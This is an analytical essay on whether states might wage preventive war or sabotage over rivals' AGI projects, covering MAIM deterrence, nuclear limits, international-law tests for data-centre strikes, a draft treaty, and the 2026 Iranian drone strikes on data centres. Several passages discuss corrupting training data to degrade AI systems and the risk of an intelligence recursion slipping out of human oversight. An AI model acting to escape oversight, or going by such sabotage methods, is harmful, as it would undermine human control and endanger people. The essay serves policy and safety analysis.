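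The expected shift in power depends heavily on how fast AGI would spread through a country's economy and armed forces. If adoption takes a decade, a state that loses the race can still catch up, so it gains less by attacking. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds AGI first.

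After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, even though a state facing a rival's monopoly seems to have more to lose. Before anyone has AGI, a state would have to risk war based on a forecast. A state that already had AGI would know what it could do, and might be able to use it to attack more effectively and with fewer losses. Like A in the factory example, it would be stronger than its rival but expect its advantage to fade. A state that is behind is more like Japan in 1941, and weaker states seldom start preventive wars.

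That explanation is plausible, but nobody can check it against experience, since no state has yet had an AGI monopoly to defend.

### How much depends on belief

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to be much more willing to act. They think states will see a rival's lead as a threat to their survival and will respond to any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. They propose a system of deterrence based on that expectation, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put them at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette's work at the low end. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, while Hendrycks and colleagues predict sabotage. They could both be right if states regularly damaged each other's AI projects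 without going to war.

Patell and Guest write that, at the extreme, a foreign government might fear that AI would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to get its way in everything indefinitely, and that Washington would use it to destroy its adversaries as independent states. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible but think rivals might act on the fear anyway.

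A rival does not have to be certain of all this, and probably won't be. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Americans would use it so ruthlessly. Suppose Beijing gave the first claim an even chance, and each later claim an even chance if the earlier ones were true. It would then put the probability of the whole danger at 12.5 per cent. Most governments would not ignore a risk of that size to their survival.

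Belief in a decisive advantage also complicates the case for racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply a greater danger of great-power war. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, and China cares most about survival, then China has a strong reason to stop the American project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the incentive for war is strongest where the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others, which is an instance of the commitment problem.

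Karl Mueller of RAND puts even more weight on beliefs in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that stability depends less on the actual speed of progress and consequences of reaching AGI than on what leaders believe about them. The AI race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a motive to attack and deterrence then fails. A false belief that a rival is about to gain an unbeatable weapon can supply that motive just as well as a true one. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it. He admits that the US government has little influence on these beliefs compared with companies that need to attract investors.

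Simulations provide some evidence that beliefs work this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, in which participants advised a simulated US government during an AI crisis. Those who saw an advantage in being first wanted a more aggressive response. Because people playing a game do not bear the consequences of a war, their choices are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

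The same reasoning can lead a government to do nothing. Mueller points out that China might let the United States reach AGI first, copy it, and rely on being better at putting it to use. Sabotage would then be counterproductive and espionage would be the priority. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. A government also has no reason to intervene if it thinks its rival is wasting money, and *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

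But a rival may also credit a government with power it lacks. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a system built by the private firm DeepMind that surpassed human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the firm's achievement as an extension of American state power.

### Why nuclear weapons limit the feared loss

James Fearon, whose model explains how a rising power can provoke an attack, doubts that AGI would cause the kind of shift in power his model requires. In his chapter of the same collection, he argues that a state with AGI still could not safely invade or conquer a state with nuclear weapons. These weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a minuscule economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 2 per cent of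 China's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon sees no reason to think that growth from AGI would overcome this protection if the enormous economic lead the United States already has cannot.

To escape this situation, a state would need either to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or to build an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to go right without a rehearsal. The targeted state could add decoys or move its missile submarines into lakes such as Baikal. It could also get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) supports Fearon's view on submarines, finding that AI has not made the oceans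 anywhere near transparent, at least "for now".

Fearon's argument has a large effect in the bargaining model. Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war with B today, and *d* is 0.9. If B's AGI would reduce A's later chance of winning to zero, A gains from war whenever *c* + 0.9*r* is below 4. If A's nuclear weapons kept its later chance at 0.4, the limit would fall to 0.4. Nuclear weapons also weaken the motive to attack by raising *c* and *r*, because a war between two nuclear powers could do each of them more harm than losing everything in dispute.

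The argument is strongest against the fear of conquest. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI well in battle might take or hold territory that its opponent does not consider vital, and he mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. On the whole, though, he expects AGI to favour defenders. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly expects AGI's first-mover advantages in war to be smaller than many assume, because modern armies adapt to deny their enemies easy victories. Smaller advantages can still matter, and a state without nuclear weapons cannot rely on Fearon's reassurance.

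A government might also fear a temporary weakness. If AGI made A's nuclear forces easier to find this year and A needed three years to hide them again, A would have a window of vulnerability even if Fearon were right about the long run. He thinks a premeditated first strike in that period is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike, a danger of preemption rather than prevention.

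Fearon complains that some discussions assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere at once, and racing would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with the result. He means this as a reason to argue more carefully, but a frightened government could accept the assumption and draw the same conclusion.

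### How a government would know it was losing

AI progress has no unit comparable to the centrifuges that inspectors could count at Natanz or the uranium they could weigh, and there is no agreed level at which a rival's system becomes intolerable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

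An essay on the forum LessWrong, *towards mutually assured cooperation*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. If people will recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, rivals have a reason to act before they can be sure. Both effects are possible, because a government that doubts AGI will matter much is likely to wait for better evidence, while one that already believes losing would be fatal may act early because there is no clear threshold to wait for.

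In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether fast progress would make the race to AGI safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is a long and ambiguous approach to AGI, in which states misjudge each other's capabilities, so the race might be safer if it were both quicker and more transparent. Brundage replies that speed itself makes companies and governments cut corners, and that a state may feel it must strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

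Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expected breakthroughs to be fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and have strong commercial reasons to announce what they have built. But companies also have commercial reasons to conceal how they made the progress, and Vaynman and Volpe accept that a state could use the visible commercial work to hide military uses.

Inspections would not easily remove the suspicion. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and are spread across so much of the economy and the armed forces. To check whether B was keeping an agreement, A's inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which could reveal industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because nuclear technology is used in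 a narrow niche, in facilities that outsiders can observe.

Suppose a company in B announces that its AI is speeding up its own research, but withholds the details so that competitors cannot copy them. A then has little way to check this alarming claim except through spies. IAPS thinks American projects are probably not secure enough to stop China from following their technical work. If so, the Chinese government may know more than the public does, though it still could not learn from stolen research results what the US government meant to do with the technology.

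Experts also disagree about how soon the danger could arrive. Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and would then take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. In the same collection, Brundage forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. He also expected it to dramatically lower the barriers to cyber warfare and biological weapons.

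If Brundage is right, governments will have far less time to prepare than Mueller assumed, and the shift in power could look much more sudden. Mueller's main point still holds, because leaders who find an early date convincing may act on it even if it is wrong. He may also be right about how many years adoption would take, since a brilliant design for a weapon still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree, as Fearon emphasises. He says his argument does not depend critically on when AGI arrives, but he accepts that a shorter timetable could be more destabilising because governments might panic.

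### What an attack could achieve

Mueller uses "preventive attack" more loosely than Levy uses "preventive war", to include cyberattacks and other covert action. An attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves, or people from researchers to investors. It could use long-range missiles, explosive sabotage, assassination, cyberattacks, propaganda, or sabotage so subtle that the victim may not notice it. Mueller compares these options by how destructive and outrageous they are, and by how easily the victim can tell who was responsible.

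The most destructive attacks on a large AI industry are hard to carry out. The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack is easier to carry out and to hide, but as Mueller notes, it will probably achieve less.

A less effective attack may only delay B's project. Suppose A expects to suffer the same loss every year once B has AGI, and again values each year at 0.9 times the one before. A one-year delay would then avoid only 10 per cent of the total loss, and a five-year delay only about 41 per cent.

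These figures make a risky attack look unattractive. If an attack would avert a share *e* of the harm but has a probability *f* of causing an equally great harm, then by the earlier formula it is worthwhile only when the probability of the danger exceeds *f*/*e*. This holds even if the attack has no other drawbacks. The table applies the formula to two imaginary attacks, a missile strike with a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war and covert sabotage with a 0.5 per cent chance.

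| How much of the loss the attack averts | Lowest probability that could justify a missile strike | Lowest probability that could justify sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent, from a year's delay | 50 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 50 per cent, if the delay also lets A overtake B | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |

A government that put the danger at 12.5 per cent would reject the missile strike if the strike gained it only a year, but could still be tempted by sabotage. This fits Mueller's view that major wars between great powers are still the easiest attacks to deter and limited, deniable attacks the hardest. It also suggests that a low chance of war is poor evidence that rivals will leave each other's AI projects alone.

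The second row is more worrying. In a close race, delaying a rival by a year might let A reach AGI first, which would be worth far more to A than the year itself. Leaders who believe that the winner takes everything would have more to fear from losing and more to gain from a short interruption. But the victim could cancel the gain by retaliating against A's project. Mueller expects the threat of such retaliation to be a weak deterrent against a state that is losing the race, since that state may be quite willing to see both projects damaged.

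### Ways to weaken the motive

Clark quotes the RAND study's suggestion that countries make attacks harder by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a whole policy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. A state confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand, and a state whose industry can absorb damage is a less tempting target.

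Resilience should help with both parts of the problem, but it has drawbacks. Mueller warned in 2025 that duplicating facilities and tightening security cost money and may slow a country's own progress, and that private companies may resist paying. He also saw a conflict with reassurance. A rival may feel safer if it knows it could disable a country's AI, so a country that fully protected its data centres would give up this way of reassuring its rivals.

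Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The obvious way is to promise this publicly, since breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. But a government that expected to dominate the world might not care about its reputation, and a later president might have different intentions. They conclude that a promise is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain overwhelming power. It is easier if rivals are unsure, because a modest increase in their confidence may be enough to keep them from attacking.

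The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Mueller had recommended such a dialogue the year before, hoping it would make the status quo a little more acceptable to both sides.

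## Classifying sabotage of an AI project that has attacked no one

A government that feared a rival's AI project would have good reason to try sabotage before war. Hendrycks and colleagues based MAIM on that expectation in March 2025. The sabotage they describe ranges from covert operations that "degrade training runs" to physical attacks on data centres. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing, so Hendrycks and colleagues hope rival powers will hold back and nobody will have to carry out the threat.

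The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAD, a state waits for an attack and then retaliates. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja explain that under MAIM a state disrupts a project when it considers the project a threat, "not in response to an attack", so MAIM does not depend on retaliation. It need not matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur, since the sabotage sets the project back either way.

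Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a description of how states will deter one another, not as a call to attack anyone. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that announced the paper, Hendrycks says that states are "already approaching" this condition. The paper advises states to keep it stable by building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see more of what goes on inside them, and explaining in advance how they might escalate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Their complaint is reasonable, because Hendrycks and Khoja also write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI on their own. This claim needs a justification because it is a judgement about what a state may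 do.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat of force as well as its use, so even a threat that nobody carries out needs a legal justification. If it would be unlawful for one state to fire a missile at another's data centre, it is hard to see how it could lawfully threaten to do so.

### "Preventive" and "preemptive" sabotage

MAIM's proponents have called the same acts both preventive and preemptive. The MAIM paper uses the phrase "preventive sabotage", and Hendrycks's announcement says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that states would threaten to "preemptively sabotage" projects that they saw as "imminent threats to their survival". This wording is closer to the language of lawful self-defence, but it was not new. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME the same week as the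 paper, had already used the phrase "preemptive sabotage".

"Imminent" refers here to a capability. Hendrycks and Khoja call the project itself an imminent threat, and the article in TIME imagines rivals acting when an American "monopoly on power" is imminent. Neither claim requires the leading state to be about to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to what they call the "US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The comparison is a good one, but it supports the label "prevention", since the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites to stop it from gaining a weapon it had not built.

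Hendrycks and Khoja use "preventive" for something worse than sabotage when they warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose "outright preventive war" if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They seem to distinguish preemption from prevention by how violent the act is. But a large air raid can be preemptive if the enemy's bombers are about to take off, and sabotage can be preventive even when it is small.

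### Three acts against a rival that is merely ahead

Suppose B's leading AI company is training a powerful system in one large data centre and expects to finish in a year. B is ahead of A but has threatened nobody. A expects to be much weaker than B once the system works.

A's mildest option is to corrupt the training data (the text and other records from which B's system learns). A's agents slip in false material that makes the system unreliable, and B's engineers lose months looking for the fault. A's motive is preventive, because it wants to stop B from growing stronger and does not expect an attack. Under Levy's definition, the operation is an alternative to preventive war because A takes no military action. Webster's test, Walzer's test and the last-window test concern when a state may use force, and A has probably not used any.

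In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Corn and Jensen apply international law to American sabotage of the data China uses to develop AI. They conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, so the United States could not sabotage it in self-defence. They also think that in most cases China's research is not a prohibited intervention in American affairs, which removes one possible basis for countermeasures. Corrupting the data would probably not be a use of force, but it could still be an unlawful intervention in China's affairs, depending partly on where the data came from and how much it matters at that stage of development.

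Corrupted data may sometimes cause harm, however. Corn and Jensen recount that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software that eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. If B's company installed its unreliable system in a power station and people died, A would find it harder to argue that it had not used force. A would have little control over this, because B decides where to install the system.

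Suppose A instead uses software to disable the data centre's cooling, and thousands of processors burn out. The Tallinn experts would call this a use of force because it damages objects, though they would probably disagree, as they did over Stuxnet, about whether it was also an armed attack. The operation therefore has to pass the tests for using force, and it fails all of them. A has a year to try other means, so its need is not "instant" in Webster's sense. B has not shown the intent to injure that Walzer requires, and its data centre is at most an ordinary step in an arms race. Even if this were A's last chance to stop the project, the operation would fail the last-window test because B has not committed itself to an attack.

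A missile strike fails for the same reasons and does far more harm. It would kill people working in the building and would almost certainly be an armed attack, which would give B the right to defend itself. Legally, A would have started the war. The table shows the results for a rival that is merely ahead.

| Test | Corrupting training data | Cyberattack that destroys equipment | Missile strike on the data centre |
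|---|---|---|---|
| Force threshold | Probably below it | A use of force, and perhaps an armed attack | An armed attack |
| Webster's necessity | Probably not needed | Fails | Fails |
| Walzer's sufficient threat | Not designed for acts short of force | Fails | Fails |
| Last window of opportunity | Probably not needed | Fails | Fails |
| Levy's motive | Preventive, as an alternative to war | Preventive, as an alternative to war if it stays covert | Preventive military action |

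A has the same reason for acting in all three columns. As with B's factory, the legal result changes only because A does more physical damage.

A might also steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, says this is arguably a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the rivals. Legally, the theft would be closer to espionage, which the law does not forbid as such. If A wants to avoid falling behind, theft could work better than a missile, at much less risk.

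### How B's plans change the category

Suppose B's president announces that once the system works, B will use it to disable A's nuclear forces and seize a disputed province. Or suppose the system is finished, and A intercepts an order for it to shut down A's air defences at dawn, minutes before B's bombers are due to cross the border. The table compares these cases with the case of a rival that is merely ahead. It covers only attacks in which A uses force, whether by software or by missile.

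| Test | B is merely ahead | B has announced hostile plans | B is about to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster's necessity | Fails | Fails while A has time for other means | Passes if nothing milder would work |
| Walzer's sufficient threat | Fails | May pass as the system nears completion | Passes |
| Last window of opportunity | Fails, because B is not committed to an attack | Disputed | Passes |
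| Levy's motive | Prevention | Prevention | Preemption |
| Majority view of the law | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful if the force is necessary and proportionate |

The president's announcement makes the most difference to Walzer's test. It changes the data centre from one more step in an arms race into part of a declared plan to injure A, so the centre can count as active preparation. A would still have to show that waiting greatly increased its danger. With a year left until completion, it could negotiate, look for allies or hide its missiles. If A had tried these, completion was a month away, and A would be defenceless once the centre was finished, a strike might pass Walzer's test even though B did not plan to attack until the following year.

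What the president says matters, but Walzer does not count boasts as threats, and politicians and company executives often talk about winning the AI race or leading the world. A government looking for a reason to strike could easily treat a speech about national greatness as a declaration of hostile intent.

The result of the last-window test is disputed because its supporters disagree about what it requires. On Brandis's version, A might be able to strike shortly before B finished. Schmitt also requires B, as the prospective attacker, to have the capability to attack, but B does not have a working system yet.

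A's strike is still preventive under Levy's classification after the announcement, because A is still trying to stop B from becoming stronger and does not expect an attack for months. A strike can therefore be preventive and still have a respectable moral defence, which is easy to miss if "preventive" is used to mean "unjustified".

The intercepted order makes A's strike preemptive, but the strike is lawful only if B is about to commit an armed attack and the strike can stop it. If B's system were about to steal industrial secrets, A would have no right to use force. Governments would disagree about whether an attack on A's stock exchange qualified as an armed attack. Corrupting the training data would be useless by then, because the system has already learned from that data. A would need to disable the computers that run the system, and even that might fail if B had copies elsewhere.

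The sabotage that is easiest to defend in law works while B is still training its system, but by the time A has a clear right to defend itself, it probably needs to break something.

### The case for acting before any attack is imminent

One argument for letting A act sooner is that superintelligence is unlike any weapon for which lawyers and philosophers designed these tests. Hendrycks and Khoja are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human help. They think a country that achieved this might get so far ahead that it could undermine nuclear deterrence and dominate its rivals completely. If they are right, A's last chance to protect itself may come while B is still doing research, before B has built a weapon or decided whom to attack.

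It would also be A's last chance to correct a mistake. If B's superintelligence could overcome every defence, A could not fall back on shelters or the threat of retaliation. On this view, a state that waits until an attack is imminent is relying on its rival's goodwill to survive.

The danger may not depend on B's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that B could lose control of its system, particularly during a recursion, when people would have little oversight of what the AIs were designing. This could happen even if B's government were peaceful and its engineers well-meaning, so a test based on hostile intent would miss the danger, however great it was. B's own allies would have as much reason to worry as A.

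This is a serious objection to the intent requirement as a moral rule. People who recklessly endanger others can lose some of their protection without wishing anyone harm, and a sufficiently dangerous AI project might be such a case. But if A is running a similar project, the argument applies to A as well, and A can hardly claim that the risk of losing control entitles it to bomb B's project. Sabotage might also increase the risk, because engineers may find it harder to control a system trained on secretly corrupted data.

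The argument from irreversible harm has a similar weakness. It supports acting when the harm is less likely, but a missile strike on a nuclear power could also cause irreversible harm.

The legal case is weaker still, because an accident is not an armed attack and so a state cannot invoke self-defence against one. International law also has a plea of necessity, which can excuse an unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea does not require the other state to have done anything wrong, so it fits loss of control better than self-defence does. But it cannot excuse aggression, and a state that contributed to the danger cannot use it. A state with no dangerous AI project of its own might be able to use the plea to excuse corrupting B's data, but it could not use it to excuse a missile strike.

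Hendrycks and Khoja expect the law to change as governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as a grave escalation. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that if a rival protects its project from sabotage and refuses inspections and talks, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Vattel reasoned in the same way about a prince who refused to give securities, and the same objection applies here, because B may be protecting its data centre in response to A's threat to attack it.

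### The draft treaty's Article XII

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long favoured an international ban backed by force. In 2023 he wrote that countries in such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. A draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns this idea into a legal procedure.

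*Article XII* argues that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every party to the treaty. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which it says "may require pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A party could act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is doing banned work or "imminently intends" to do it. The party could sabotage the project by cyber operations, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military force. This applies to states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

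The draft treaty includes more safeguards than MAIM does. Force is a last resort, and except in emergencies a party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a regime, and it must publicly explain what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop. The treaty's Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. Whoever launched Stuxnet did none of this. The procedure comes close to the later inquiry that Buchanan and Keohane wanted.

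The article applies "imminently" to research. If B plans to switch on a banned data centre next Monday, A may act this week, even if B has no intention of attacking anyone. In strategists' terms, the article authorises prevention under the name of preemption. It also replaces Walzer's sufficient threat with something closer to a sufficient risk, since A does not have to show that B means any harm.

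Consent might provide another legal basis for operations against parties to the treaty. A state that joined would agree in advance not to treat a properly conducted operation as aggression. It is doubtful that this agreement would still count if the state objected when the missiles were on their way, because the Charter prevails over other treaties that conflict with it. Even so, the state would have broken a rule it had accepted.

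If A and its allies sign a treaty and B stays out, the treaty does not remove B's protection under the UN Charter. A and its allies would still have to show that B's project met the conditions for self-defence in Article 51, and calling research a threat in a treaty does not make it an armed attack. The Security Council could authorise force against B, but the United States and China could each veto action against their own projects. Ratification by nearly every state would be much better evidence of a new rule than speeches by three allied governments, but it would be least persuasive against a state that refused to sign, which is the one the others would most want to stop.

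### Objections to a system of threatened sabotage

Within days of the MAIM paper, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which describes the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing everyone else. Their reply is convincing if B's president has announced a plan of conquest, but much less so if B is merely ahead. In that case, it revives the argument that a state may fight to preserve the balance of power.

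Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or continues and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. For example, if the project costs B 10 and success would be worth 100, B gains from trying unless A's sabotage has more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project for good.

Abecassis thinks that sabotage is unlikely to be nearly that reliable. Engineers track a system's performance closely during training, so they might notice the interference and return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, he notes, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. He therefore expects that a state would have to threaten something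 worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would be even harder to justify, because self-defence permits only the force needed to deal with the attack. Bombing B's ports to make it abandon a data centre would be coercion, however dangerous the data centre was.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if the race continued. The threat of sabotage might lead B to avoid its riskiest methods and spend money on protection instead of research. This seems more plausible than B giving up, but it is a smaller benefit to weigh against the risk of war.

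Critics also doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI advances in many small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence. Suppose A's spies need six weeks to discover a recursion and its ministers need two more to decide how to respond. A then has about four months to act if the recursion takes six months, but if it takes three weeks, B will finish before A learns that it has begun.

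Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, for instance at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see a chip factory more easily than they can see what a program is doing. But an earlier line is harder to defend as self-defence because it is further from any attack. If A bombed a chip factory because its chips might one day train a system that might one day threaten A, the raid would be at least as clearly preventive as the raid on B's weapons factory.

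The threats may also not be credible. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They also observe that governments regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. MAIM would require governments to reverse that attitude, so its threats may not deter anybody yet.

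Michael Mazarr, who worked on the RAND response, later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. He also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances. If so, no single moment would be A's last chance, and the last-window argument would lose much of its basis. But he accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden breakthrough might act on that belief.

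Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a declared policy of early sabotage can add to the danger. If B knows that A plans to disable B's project at a certain point, B has a reason to hide its progress, speed up or strike A's cyber forces first.

### Data centres attacked during the 2026 Iran war

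States have attacked data centres, though not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that a drone perhaps aimed at something nearby damaged a third in Bahrain soon afterwards. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats all three as targets and calls this the first documented military operation to deliberately target commercial data centres. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

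Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the Iranian strikes disrupted banking and payments. The digital rights group SMEX says later attacks did more damage in Bahrain and that Amazon expects full restoration to take months. But Amazon could advise customers to move their work to other regions, and Moffet and Travers count more than 900 Amazon data centres in over 50 countries. Drones can put a data centre out of action, but stopping a company that can move its work elsewhere is much harder. A project that depended on one enormous site would be more vulnerable.

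Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. This justification concerns a war Iran was already fighting, so the attacks do not fit the categories of preemption and prevention that apply to sabotage of a peaceful rival. Iran was also already in an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain, because it had launched hundreds of drones and missiles at them and other neighbouring states on 28 February. The lawyers writing for Just Security leave aside the *jus ad bellum* question of whether Iran had any right to use force on Emirati or Bahraini territory.

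They ask instead whether the buildings were lawful targets under the law of armed conflict. A data centre is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. The attacker must establish this before striking, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a building to find out what it was for. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must presume the building is civilian.

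No public evidence shows that any army was using these data centres. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that they were very likely purely civilian and therefore unlawful targets. Moffet and Travers go further and call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. They lack the information to reach a verdict on the strikes in Tehran, but warn that such attacks risk being indiscriminate. According to SMEX, one of the Tehran sites was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

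Many data centres serve soldiers and civilians at once. The United States and Israel hold that if an army uses part of such a building, the whole building becomes a target, and the attacker need not weigh the damage to civilian servers inside it. The Red Cross thinks the attacker must count that damage and try to reduce it. In its view, a cyber operation that disabled only the military servers could be lawful even if a missile strike on the building would not be.

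If A and B were already at war, A would have to show what B's data centre was doing for B's armed forces before striking it, but not that B was about to attack. Just Security adds that having trained an AI system before the system was used in war does not make a data centre a lawful target. The data centre must be in military use now, or its owner must plan to use it that way. Even during a war, B's lead in AI would not make its data centre a lawful target.
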